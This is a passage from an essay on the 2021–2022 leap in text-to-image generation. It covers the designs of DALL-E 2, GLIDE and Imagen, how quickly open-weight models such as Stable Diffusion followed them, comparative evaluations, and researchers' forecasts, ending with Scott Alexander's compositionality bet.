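$$p(x \mid y) = p(z \mid y)\;p(x \mid z, y)$$

where $z$ is the picture's CLIP vector. This is an exact identity, since CLIP always gives the same vector for the same picture. One network, the prior, handles the first factor, and another, the decoder, handles the second.

The prior is itself a diffusion model, but it denoises vectors instead of pictures. In training, it receives the caption and a noisy version of the CLIP vector for the matching picture, and predicts the clean vector:

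$$L_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)}, t, y) - z\rVert^2\right]$$

To generate a vector, the program starts from random numbers and denoises them in 64 steps. It does this twice and keeps the vector that better matches CLIP's vector for the caption.

In tests with small models, Ramesh and colleagues found that using a prior worked slightly better than feeding the caption's CLIP vector straight to the decoder. A decoder trained on text vectors had an FID of 9.16 on their test set, compared with 7.99 for a prior and decoder together. Raters chose the version with the prior 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for matching the caption, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

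DALL-E 2's decoder is GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter network with the CLIP vector as an extra input. It generates a picture 64 pixels wide in 250 steps. Two more diffusion models then enlarge the picture, first to 256 pixels and then to 1,024, using only the smaller picture and not the caption. The team degraded the small pictures during training so that these models could handle flaws in the decoder's output.

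The CLIP vector also let users supply a photograph instead of a caption and get variations on it, or blend two pictures by moving gradually from one picture's vector to the other's.

### DALL-E 2 against GLIDE

DALL-E 2's FID of 10.39 was 15% below GLIDE's. Ramesh and colleagues again used MS-COCO captions for the human comparison. To judge diversity, raters compared two grids of 16 pictures, all made from the same caption.

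| Question | DALL-E 2 preferred over GLIDE |
|---|---|
| Photorealism | 48.9% ± 3.1 |
| Caption match | 45.3% ± 3.0 |
| Diversity | 70.5% ± 2.8 |

DALL-E 2 and GLIDE tied on photorealism, and GLIDE matched captions slightly better, by more than the margin of error. DALL-E 2 amazed the public in April, but on these two measures it did not beat a model that OpenAI had published four months earlier.

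DALL-E 2's main advantage over GLIDE was variety. When GLIDE's guidance is turned up for a prompt about red roses in a green vase, the pictures converge on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. In DALL-E 2, the prior sets these before the guided decoder starts, so stronger guidance in the decoder improves the lighting and shadows without making the pictures more alike. Even when GLIDE's guidance was lowered to a setting where it was about as realistic as DALL-E 2 and matched captions about as well, its pictures were less varied.

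The test wasn't entirely even, because DALL-E 2's decoder trained for 800,000 steps, while GLIDE's main network trained for 2.5 million with the same batch size. DALL-E 2 might have come out ahead with longer training.

### Was the production version better?

A more serious objection is that this comparison did not include the DALL-E 2 that people used. OpenAI trained that production version for longer, with a modified design and a larger dataset filtered for attractive pictures as well as for safety. The showpiece images in the paper come from the production version.

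OpenAI's published comparison of DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E offers a rough check. Evaluators compared 1,000 images from each model and preferred DALL-E 2 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for caption matching. GLIDE's figures were 87% and 69% against DALL-E images chosen by CLIP. BigDATAwire (2022) reported OpenAI's figures in May, so they don't reflect a later upgrade.

If the two tests were otherwise alike, Elo arithmetic would predict that raters choose DALL-E 2 over GLIDE about 54% of the time for realism and 53% for captions, a lead small enough that sampling error could explain it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether CLIP selected the first DALL-E's pictures in the DALL-E 2 test. If it didn't, the relevant figures for GLIDE are 84% and 80%, and DALL-E 2 comes out ahead on realism but behind on captions. Comparing two strong models by their results against the same weak one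 is also not a very sensitive method.

So the production version may well have been better than the one in the paper, but these numbers don't show a large improvement over GLIDE. The test questions probably didn't cover some of what impressed people. DALL-E 2's pictures had 16 times as many pixels as GLIDE's, the training data favoured good-looking images and, most importantly, people could see what DALL-E 2 made.

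### Imagen

Google's Imagen followed in May. Its main idea was to use a text encoder that had never been trained on pictures. GLIDE's encoder learned language from captions alone, and CLIP's learned from captions paired with images. Saharia and colleagues instead used T5-XXL, the encoder of a Google language model trained on about 800 gigabytes of text. It has 4.6 billion parameters, more than Imagen's three diffusion models combined. The team kept it frozen, meaning they didn't change its parameters during training. They could therefore compute the vectors for every caption once, in advance, so the large encoder added almost no compute to training.

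The rest of Imagen is a cascade of three models. The first, with 2 billion parameters, generates the picture at 64 pixels, and two smaller ones enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024. Both enlarging models also use the caption, unlike DALL-E 2's. In training, their inputs are small pictures with varying amounts of added noise, plus the noise level. They learn to rely less on noisier pictures, which makes them better at correcting mistakes from the previous stage. Imagen has no prior, so its design is simpler than DALL-E 2's.

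Imagen could also use stronger guidance than earlier models. Strong guidance improves the match with the caption but can push pixel values out of range, as in the earlier example, where a pixel's estimate reached 1.225 on a scale that ends at 1. The network was not trained on such values but must use them in the next step, so errors build up and the picture ends up garish or even blank.

The simple remedy is to cut every value off at 1 and −1. That prevents blank pictures, but values of 1.225 and 1.4 both become pure white, so the detail between them is lost. Imagen instead uses dynamic thresholding, which finds, at each step, a value $s$ that exceeds nearly all the pixels' absolute values, for instance 99.5% of them. If $s$ is greater than 1, it cuts the pixels off at $s$ and $-s$ and divides them all by $s$. With $s = 1.4$, a pixel at 1.225 becomes 0.875 and one at 0.7 becomes 0.5. The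 brightest areas keep their detail, and the colours look more natural.

Imagen's FID of 7.27 beat even the best score from a model trained on COCO, *Make-A-Scene*'s 7.55. But Imagen trained on about 860 million captioned pictures, more than three times as many as GLIDE, so its lead doesn't show how much the new encoder or the thresholding contributed. In separate tests, Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the diffusion model.

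### Imagen against real photographs

On 200 captions from MS-COCO, raters chose Imagen's picture over the original photograph as more realistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would be an even split. The figure rose to 43.9% when the team left out captions that mentioned people. In a separate test of how well pictures matched their captions, Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100, nearly matching the photographs' 91.9.

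These are strong results for everyday scenes, but they don't show that the images were nearly perfect. Raters saw them at 256 pixels, which hides small flaws, and choosing between two images doesn't measure how fake the rejected one looked. *Photorealism, Bias, and Beyond* reports a separate evaluation in which people rated the photorealism of single images from 26 text-to-image models. Real MS-COCO photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5, while no model scored above 3. DALL-E 2 was among the best models.

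If a model's images already match MS-COCO's captions about as well as the photographs do, as the near-tie on prompt fidelity suggests, those captions can't show whether a later model is better.

### DrawBench

Saharia and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, DrawBench, with 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some prompts ask for particular colours, numbers or positions, such as "A black apple and a green backpack". Others contain rare words, misspellings or text that should appear in the picture, or describe something implausible, such as a horse riding an astronaut. For each prompt, raters compared eight random pictures from one model with eight from another. They chose the set with higher quality and the set that fitted the prompt better, or said they had no preference. Each category had 25 raters.

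Overall, raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, GLIDE and the two other systems tested. Against the public version of DALL-E 2, it won clearly on quality in all 11 categories and on prompt fidelity in 7. Its largest leads included those on prompts involving colours, positions and written text. Against GLIDE, it won 10 categories on quality and 8 on fidelity.

In those two sets of results, the production version of DALL-E 2 did about as well against Imagen as GLIDE did, which is another hint that it was not far better than GLIDE. Counting categories is crude, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, but a far better model should have done visibly better.

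DrawBench's design also favored Imagen in some ways. Imagen's own developers devised it, as The Next Web (2022) pointed out. Two of its categories consist of difficult prompts from a critical analysis of DALL-E 2 and a Reddit forum about it, where people were already testing that model's limits. The choice of prompts can't easily explain Imagen's clean sweep on picture quality, though. *Google Imagen 3 Raises the Bar* reports that Google later used DrawBench to evaluate Imagen 3.

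A second DrawBench comparison tested the text encoder more directly. The team trained two diffusion models of a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's text encoder. Their FID and CLIP scores were similar on MS-COCO, the standard test, but on DrawBench's harder prompts, raters found that the T5-XXL version matched the text better in all 11 categories.

### What the models still got wrong

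Models still had difficulty matching descriptions to the right objects. Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E 2 often mixed up the colours, more so than GLIDE. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the CLIP vector, which seems to record that a picture contains red, blue and two cubes, but not which cube is which colour. When they encoded pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, objects again swapped colours. The decoder also receives the caption, but this helped little. Using the CLIP vector made DALL-E 2's pictures more varied but also made it worse at following some prompts.

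DALL-E 2 also struggled to render written text. When asked for a sign that says "deep learning", it produced garbled letters. The CLIP vector probably doesn't store exact spelling, and the text encoder receives words as whole chunks rather than as individual letters. Imagen rendered text much better.

DALL-E 2 also lost detail in busy scenes such as Times Square, which Ramesh and colleagues attributed to generating each image at 64×64 pixels first and then enlarging it. Neither DALL-E 2 nor Imagen could reverse a familiar relationship. When asked for a horse riding an astronaut, both drew the astronaut riding the horse in every attempt, according to ETCentric's *Google’s Imagen AI Model Makes Advances in Text-to-Image*.

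Google Research acknowledged on its *Imagen* page that the model had "serious limitations when generating images depicting people" and was biased towards lighter skin tones and Western gender stereotypes. Google cited such biases and the risk of misuse when it decided not to release Imagen's code or a public demo.

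## How fast open models followed

Google did not release Imagen, and OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only as a service on its own computers. But on 22 August 2022, just over four months after DALL-E 2, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that this was the crucial difference from DALL-E.

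If outsiders could catch up that quickly, the 2022 leap probably relied on knowledge that many groups already had. But catching up can mean rebuilding the published design, releasing weights that others can use, or matching the original's quality, and these took different lengths of time.

### From DALL-E to Imagen

Ding, Yang and colleagues published *CogView*, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in May 2021, four months after OpenAI announced the first DALL-E. Its design closely resembles DALL-E's, but it takes Chinese captions. The team, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, wrote that DALL-E had independently proposed the same idea, so the four months probably don't measure how long copying takes. They had the same problem with 16-bit numbers as OpenAI but solved it differently, by keeping the values inside the network from growing too large. CogView's FID was about the same as DALL-E's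 (27.10 against 27.50), and better when both sets of pictures were blurred.

DALL-E mini, from July 2021, was a much smaller copy of DALL-E. According to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, it had about 0.4 billion parameters and trained for three days on a single Google machine. Training would have cost less than $200, and experiments about $1,000 more. The cost was low partly because the team started from a picture compressor and a language model that others had trained. The team acknowledged that DALL-E's pictures were much better.

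The Russian bank Sber released the weights of a similar model ten months after DALL-E. The upload history of ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021) dates the first weights to 1 November 2021, and Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)* describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 120 million captioned pictures. Sber also built a version with 12 billion parameters, as many as DALL-E, but people had to request access to it. The project's page on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, gives that version's FID on MS-COCO as 15.4. Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* puts the project's computing at 24,256 GPU-days, so a full-sized rebuild was still expensive.

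OpenAI released the weights of a small GLIDE model, trained on filtered data, along with the paper. Nichol and colleagues found that this model drew even an orange triangle less faithfully than their small model trained on unfiltered data. The filter hadn't removed such shapes, so they suspected that the smaller dataset was the cause.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) matched GLIDE much more closely. The team published their method in December 2021, the same month as GLIDE, and added a text-to-image model in April 2022. That model had 1.45 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GLIDE, and its FID was 12.63, against GLIDE's 12.24.

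Stable Diffusion grew out of this method and has no equivalent of DALL-E 2's prior. In December 2022, the South Korean company Kakao Brain released Karlo, the first open model to copy DALL-E 2's design. A research lab at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF in April 2023, which copied Imagen's frozen T5-XXL text encoder and its cascade of diffusion models.

The table counts calendar months from the announcement of the original to the release of the follower's weights.

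| Original | Open-weight follower | Design | Weights | Months | As good as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, Jan 2021 | CogView | very similar | May 2021 | 4 | about equal on FID |
| | DALL-E mini | similar, far smaller | Jul 2021 | 6 | no |
| | ruDALL-E Malevich | similar, smaller | Nov 2021 | 10 | unclear |
| GLIDE, Dec 2021 | GLIDE (filtered) | same, smaller | Dec 2021 | 0 | no |
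| | Latent diffusion | different | Apr 2022 | 4 | about equal on FID |
| DALL-E 2, Apr 2022 | Stable Diffusion | different | Aug 2022 | 4 | disputed on FID, behind with raters |
| | Karlo | same | Dec 2022 | 8 | unclear |
| Imagen, May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF | very similar | Apr 2023 | 11 | on FID, probably not on prompts |

Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2. Its developers had published their main method before DALL-E 2 appeared, so the delay was mostly the time they needed to scale it up. The close copies of DALL-E 2 and Imagen took at least twice as long.

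### Hobbyists and CLIP

OpenAI announced CLIP and the first DALL-E on the same day. It published trained versions of CLIP but kept DALL-E's main network private. Within weeks, hobbyists were using CLIP to turn existing image generators into text-to-image programs.

Their programs feed random inputs to a generator, which produces a picture. CLIP scores how well the picture matches the prompt, and the program calculates how to change the inputs to raise that score. After hundreds of rounds, the picture roughly matches the prompt. Ryan Murdock's Big Sleep, from January 2021, did this with BigGAN, the ImageNet generator. That spring, Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer, replaced BigGAN with VQGAN, a picture compressor that Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer had developed. All three later worked on latent diffusion.

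VQGAN+CLIP needed no training of its own and could produce pictures of any size that fitted in memory. But it was slow because it had to run a separate search for each picture, and people mostly used it for dreamlike art. Crowson then used CLIP to steer one of OpenAI's public ImageNet diffusion models. Nichol and colleagues included this kind of combination as a baseline in the GLIDE paper.

Large companies also used ideas from hobbyists. Rombach and colleagues cite a tweet from "Rivers Have Wings", Crowson's online name, for the guidance in Meta's Make-A-Scene. By August 2022 Crowson was Stability AI's lead generative AI developer, and the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Crowson's work alongside DALL-E 2 and Imagen.

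### The LAION datasets

OpenAI also did not release the captioned pictures it had used to train DALL-E and CLIP. LAION, a German non-profit, built a public substitute. Volunteers collected pictures from the web along with the short descriptions that website owners attach to them. They then used CLIP to turn each picture and its description into vectors, and discarded pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.3.

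In 2021, LAION-400M had 400 million image-caption pairs, more than the 250 million that OpenAI used for DALL-E and GLIDE. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with more than 5 billion. LAION published web links and captions, so users had to download the pictures themselves. For Stable Diffusion's training, a model based on CLIP selected pictures that people were likely to find beautiful, relying partly on ratings by the system's early testers.

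Google used the open data too. Almost half of the roughly 860 million pairs behind Imagen came from LAION-400M.

### How latent diffusion works

A pixel-based diffusion model processes every pixel at every denoising step, so it does a lot of computation on detail that nobody notices, such as the exact grain of a wall. Latent diffusion first compresses the picture, then runs the whole diffusion process on the compressed version, called the latent.

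Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks a picture $x$ to a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns it back into a picture. The two learn to make the restored picture look like the original. A discriminator also checks small patches, which prevents blurry results. Stable Diffusion therefore uses GAN training, even though a diffusion model generates the latents for new pictures.

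Stable Diffusion's encoder divides width and height by 8 and stores four numbers at each position. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of

$$512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432$$

numbers, while its latent has only

$$64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384.$$

That is 48 times fewer.

In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed. The program adds noise to the latent, and a network learns to predict that noise, with the same squared-error loss as ordinary diffusion. A text encoder produces one vector per caption token. These vectors enter the network through cross-attention, which gives each position in the latent a weighted mixture of them, much as in AttnGAN.

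To make a picture, the program fills a 64-by-64-by-4 array with random numbers and removes the noise step by step. The decoder runs only once, at the end.

How much can the encoder compress a picture before too much is lost? Rombach and colleagues compressed and restored ImageNet photographs and measured the FID between the results and the originals. These are some of their encoders, with DALL-E's for comparison:

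| Width and height divided by | Stored per position | Reduction | FID after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 numbers | 16× | 0.27 |
| 8 (as in Stable Diffusion) | 4 numbers | 48× | 0.90 |
| 16 | 8 numbers | 96× | 2.63 |
| 32 | 16 numbers | 192× | 7.3 |
| 8 (DALL-E) | 1 token | 192× | 32.01 |

DALL-E's tokens and these numbers take up different amounts of storage, so the reductions aren't strictly comparable, but DALL-E's compressor lost far more than the one with four numbers per position. Transformers need much more computation for long sequences, so DALL-E's developers compressed images heavily. A diffusion network built from convolutions can handle a larger latent.

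Too little compression is also a problem. Rombach and colleagues used a single A100 chip to train models that had different encoders but the same number of parameters and training steps. After 2 million steps on ImageNet, the model that reduced width and height eightfold had an FID 38 points better than the one that worked on pixels. The model with the heaviest compression stopped improving early, because diffusion training can't restore information the encoder has discarded.

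Using fewer numbers saves a lot of computing, but the savings aren't proportional to the reduction. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, the encoder with a 16-fold reduction made training about 2.7 times as fast and generation four to five times as fast, depending on the picture's size.

### What Stable Diffusion cost

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the Munich research group behind latent diffusion, gives the training time as 150,000 chip-hours on A100s. It lists 256 chips, which would have taken about 24 days. Stability AI wrote at the launch that it had trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 A100s, but the full cluster would have finished in a day and a half, so the training run evidently needed only a small part of it.

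Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, which works out at $4 per chip-hour. That was too much for most university groups, but a start-up could easily afford it. The figure leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of training CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion used without further training.

The developers first trained the model on 256-by-256-pixel pictures with English captions from LAION, then on 512-by-512 pictures, and finally on the more attractive ones. In the last phase they dropped 10% of the captions so that users could use classifier-free guidance.

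Stable Diffusion used 6.9 gigabytes of memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so it could run on a good gaming graphics card. On an A100, it took 3.7 seconds per picture, compared with GLIDE's 15. Before the public release, Stability AI had given the code to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

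Repeating the work soon became much cheaper. By April 2023, the company MosaicML had trained its own version of Stable Diffusion 2 for less than $50,000, partly by computing the latents and text vectors once, in advance. In 2024, a team led by Sony AI trained a model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890. Its FID was 12.7, about the same as that of the 2022 latent diffusion model, so it matched part of what had been a frontier result two years earlier.

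### Was it as good as DALL-E 2?

Stable Diffusion seems to have beaten DALL-E 2 on zero-shot FID, the usual score, where lower is better. *StyleGAN-T* (Sauer, Karras and colleagues, 2023) lists 8.59 for Stable Diffusion and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. The Stable Diffusion figure comes from other teams' measurements, because the model's developers had not tuned it for FID.

But *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured an FID of 17.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the best of several guidance settings. Its human judges ranked the model just below DALL-E 2. One FID measurement puts Stable Diffusion clearly ahead of DALL-E 2 and the other puts it far behind, so FID can't settle the question.

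*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), a Stanford-led project by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), is the broadest comparison based on human ratings. It tested 26 models with their default settings, and at least five people rated each picture in the human evaluations. The table shows win rates, meaning the chance that a model beats another picked at random from the 26. "Reasoning" covers prompts about numbers, positions and relations between objects.

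| Model | Caption match | Photorealism | Aesthetics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.843 | 0.993 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.843 | 0.527 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.691 | 0.88 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| DeepFloyd IF (largest) | 0.589 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| DALL-E mini | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.787 | 0.487 |
| CogView2 | 0.074 | 0.12 | 0.553 | 0.02 |

Stable Diffusion did not match DALL-E 2, which beat it in all four columns. The gap looks fairly small for photorealism, where only three models ranked above Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two of those were modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The gap looks larger for following prompts. According to its own model card, Stable Diffusion does poorly on requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere and can't produce legible text.

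Win rates don't show how big the differences were, though. A model that scored a hundredth of a point above every rival would have a win rate of 1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of 1.4, had a win rate of 0.197 for aesthetics, against 0.667 for 1.4, which suggests that small differences can change win rates a lot. HEIM tested the version of DALL-E 2 that OpenAI was offering in 2023, which may have been better than the one from April 2022.

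CogView2 did worst in three of the four columns, even though its formal version came out in March 2022, only weeks before DALL-E 2, according to THUDM, the Tsinghua group's GitHub page. The English prompts put it at a disadvantage because it handles Chinese better. Even so, the group had quickly rebuilt the first DALL-E's design without producing a model that could compete with the systems of 2022.

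Open weights let other people improve on Stable Diffusion. Sixteen of the 26 entries in HEIM were versions of it or systems built on it. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which its makers had trained further on high-quality photographs, tied with DALL-E 2 on aesthetics and nearly matched it on photorealism. But Lee and colleagues found no model available by July 2023, 15 months after DALL-E 2's announcement, that matched captions better than DALL-E 2 did.

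### Shared knowledge, and the case of Imagen

Stable Diffusion combined work from many places. The diffusion method and classifier-free guidance came from academic and Google researchers, the text encoder from OpenAI, the training data from LAION, and the image compression method from researchers in Munich. The idea of keeping the text encoder frozen came from the Imagen paper, according to the model card. Within four months of GLIDE's release, a university group had nearly matched its FID using a method the group had published at the same time as GLIDE. This suggests that OpenAI's results did not depend on a secret.

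Open developers relied on a model OpenAI had released, CLIP, as well as on shared knowledge. LAION used CLIP to filter its data, and Stable Diffusion used it to encode prompts. If OpenAI had kept CLIP private, others would have had to train a replacement first. Followers also knew that large text-to-image diffusion models worked, which makes it easier to justify spending $600,000 on one.

Imagen is the best evidence that not everything important was common knowledge. Google had described the design in detail and had already published T5-XXL, and much of the training data was public. DeepFloyd IF, an open model based on that design, still took 11 months. Its makers reported an FID of 6.66, better than Imagen's 7.27. But in HEIM it matched captions less well than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and far less well than DALL-E 2, which had lost to Imagen in Google's tests. The comparison with Imagen is indirect,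 because Lee and colleagues, who ran HEIM, had no access to Imagen and used different raters and prompts from Google's. It suggests that a published design and a good FID weren't enough to reproduce Imagen's prompt fidelity.

DeepFloyd IF ranked second, behind DALL-E 2, on reasoning prompts. This fits Google's finding that Imagen's large language encoder helped mainly on difficult prompts. So the encoder's advantage seems to have carried over to DeepFloyd IF, while something else in Imagen's training, plausibly better captions or more careful engineering, did not.

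The short delays are good evidence that OpenAI had no lasting technical monopoly on attractive, fairly realistic pictures. They are weaker evidence about whether 2022 was a break in the trend, because people can also quickly copy an advance that does break the trend. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power, but the Soviet Union tested its first only four years after the United States.

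### Open image models in late 2026

Some of the groups that followed DALL-E in 2021 have continued to publish weights. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released CogView4, a model with 6 billion parameters, in March 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use (European Open Source AI Index, *CogView*). That November, Sber released the weights of its Kandinsky 5.0 image and video models (Hipolito, 2025, *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*).

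Release dates alone don't show how far open image models trail the best closed ones in late 2026. Measuring that gap in months would require repeated tests in which the same people rate open and closed models on the same prompts. The time needed to rebuild a design has also become harder to measure, because companies publish less. OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3 explained how the company had improved its training captions but left out how it built and trained the model, so nobody could copy it as DeepFloyd had copied Imagen.

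## What people expected and how they reacted in 2022

Astonishment among researchers at pictures like DALL-E 2's would be some evidence of a real jump. If researchers had expected such pictures by 2022, the public's astonishment would mostly show how little people had followed the field. But hardly anyone wrote down a dated forecast for text-to-image generation, so much of the evidence about what researchers expected is recollection.

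### Forecasts before DALL-E 2

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told VentureBeat (2023) that it "has been clear for years that this future was coming fast". Clune recalled telling a journalist in 2016 that within a few years people would be able to describe any image, such as Donald Trump smirking as he takes a bribe from Vladimir Putin, and have AI produce it. That is roughly what happened, but Clune was speaking after the fact, and people are more likely to remember their predictions that came true.

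Others quoted in the same article were more surprised. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, called diffusion "a breakthrough that most of us working in the area did not see". Aditya Ramesh, who worked on both DALL-E models, had expected the technology to become useful to consumers, but not so soon. He had thought DALL-E 2 would be just an update. He also said that when his colleague Alex Nichol first tried classifier-free guidance during the earlier work on GLIDE, nobody on the team expected it to improve the results so much.

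In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The full list, in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, includes folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and composing a hit song, but not making images from text. By Alexander's count, the 2016 forecasts were too early about as often as too late. In summer 2022, Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group, whose forecasts were much too late. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than the median forecast and some before the survey went out. So even in the summer of DALL-E 2, researchers underestimated how far AI had come on other tasks.

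The closest thing to a dated forecast is a question about video on the forecasting site Metaculus. In Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019), which was open until the end of 2021, 74 forecasters predicted when a model would generate such a video at 256 by 256 pixels. Their median was January 2023. That was too early, but two minutes of video is much harder to generate than one still picture, so they presumably thought convincing stills were close. A May 2021 question, Metaculus' *When will credible sources reveal the existence of something similar to DALL-E* (2021), was about a significantly bigger model. Size turned out to be the wrong thing to watch, since the main network of DALL-E 2 was less than a third the size of the first DALL-E.

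### Gwern's case that the faults were fixable

On 1 May 2022, Swimmer963, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a list of observations from trying the model. DALL-E 2 was excellent at the kinds of images common on stock-photo sites. It struggled with anime, realistic faces, lettering and scenes with several characters.

The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern replied in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* that known techniques could fix all of these problems. Gwern blamed the trouble with faces and anime on OpenAI's choices, since other companies' models drew them well. Gwern also argued that lettering couldn't be hard in principle, because the first DALL-E had been better at it and some much smaller models did it well.

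Gwern blamed the muddled scenes on the CLIP vector at the centre of DALL-E 2. The vector has a fixed size, however many details the prompt contains. CLIP is also trained by matching pictures to captions, and this training rarely includes two pictures of the same objects in different arrangements, so it does little to teach CLIP the difference between a red box on a blue box and a blue box on a red one. Gwern suggested letting users bypass the vector and use GLIDE directly, and eventually replacing CLIP's small text encoder with a proper language model.

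Imagen used a large language model's encoder, and in Google's tests it followed difficult prompts better. Gwern apparently made this prediction before Imagen appeared in late May, which makes it the best on record from that spring. Despite the title, the prediction depended as much on undoing a design choice as on scale. Lettering took longer to fix. In a 2026 update, Gwern wrote that several image generators could produce large amounts of accurate text and that people had largely forgotten the problem.

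### What the sceptics disputed

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the model 14 deliberately difficult captions within weeks of its launch and got ten pictures for each. At least one picture was entirely right for five of the captions, but no caption had all ten right.

Some of the failures were odd. When they asked for an old man talking to his parents, no picture showed him with two even older people. When they asked for a man in the shadow of a maple tree on a January afternoon in New England, DALL-E 2 correctly drew the tree without leaves, which they had thought might be hard, but never put the man in the shadow.

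Marcus and colleagues nevertheless called the visual quality "stunning". They pointed out that whether such results count as success depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, but a safety-critical system has to be right every time. Since they chose captions to expose weaknesses, five out of 14 is weak evidence of how often DALL-E 2 failed on ordinary requests.

After Imagen came out, Marcus (2022), in *Horse rides astronaut*, discussed how both models got a request for a horse riding an astronaut backwards. A Google scientist had found a wording that made Imagen draw this correctly, so Marcus concluded that the model could draw the scene but had failed to understand the plain request. That October, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reported that DALL-E 2 also broke basic rules about which word refers to which thing, though the paper's hand-written prompts couldn't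 show how common the problem was. These critics objected to how the models handled language, but largely accepted that the pictures looked good.

### A bet on five prompts

The same weakness led to a bet with a deadline. In *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, Alexander described his attempts to get DALL-E 2 to design windows, one of which produced a cross between a woman and a raven. He guessed that a few months of research would solve such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that they were "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

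In *My Bet*, published in June 2022, Alexander explained why he accepted. Marcus had published lists of questions that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander tried them on a newer version of GPT-3, which answered five to seven of the nine GPT-2 questions correctly and about four and a half of the six GPT-3 questions. He expected image models to improve in the same way. He conceded that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about what such models lack.

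The stake was $100 and the deadline 1 June 2025. The prompts asked for

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

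A model could generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced a picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

### The early claim of victory

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had passed, with three of the five prompts right. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts for him. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so robots took their place. Parti got two right, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Google had presented Imagen in May, so if Alexander's grading was right, a model that could win the bet already existed when he made it.

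Alexander's readers objected to the grading, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting the best version. They split evenly on the llama, whose "bell" was a globe near its rump. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. In a separate comparison, 20 raters preferred Imagen's pictures on three prompts and DALL-E 2's on two, which is not a clear lead. Alexander retracted his claim on 8 October.

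Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, argued that five prompts were too few for a test, that Alexander had picked the best result from several models, and that allowing ten tries was far too generous. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly in one picture out of ten. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It would probably win, because its chance of passing three or more of the five prompts is about 77%.

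Marcus preferred Winoground, a 1,600-item test that pairs captions containing the same words in a different order. No model tested on it had done much better than chance, while people scored about 90%. But models taking the test match captions with existing pictures, so it doesn't directly measure their ability to draw. Alexander accepted some of the statistical points but still maintained that Imagen's improvement over DALL-E 2 was some evidence for his view.

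### How the bet ended

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would win the bet in 2023, but none did. Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported a new test in January 2024, in which DALL-E 3 did better than Midjourney but passed only two prompts.

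In December 2024, the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. The bet was settled on 1 June 2025, when GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

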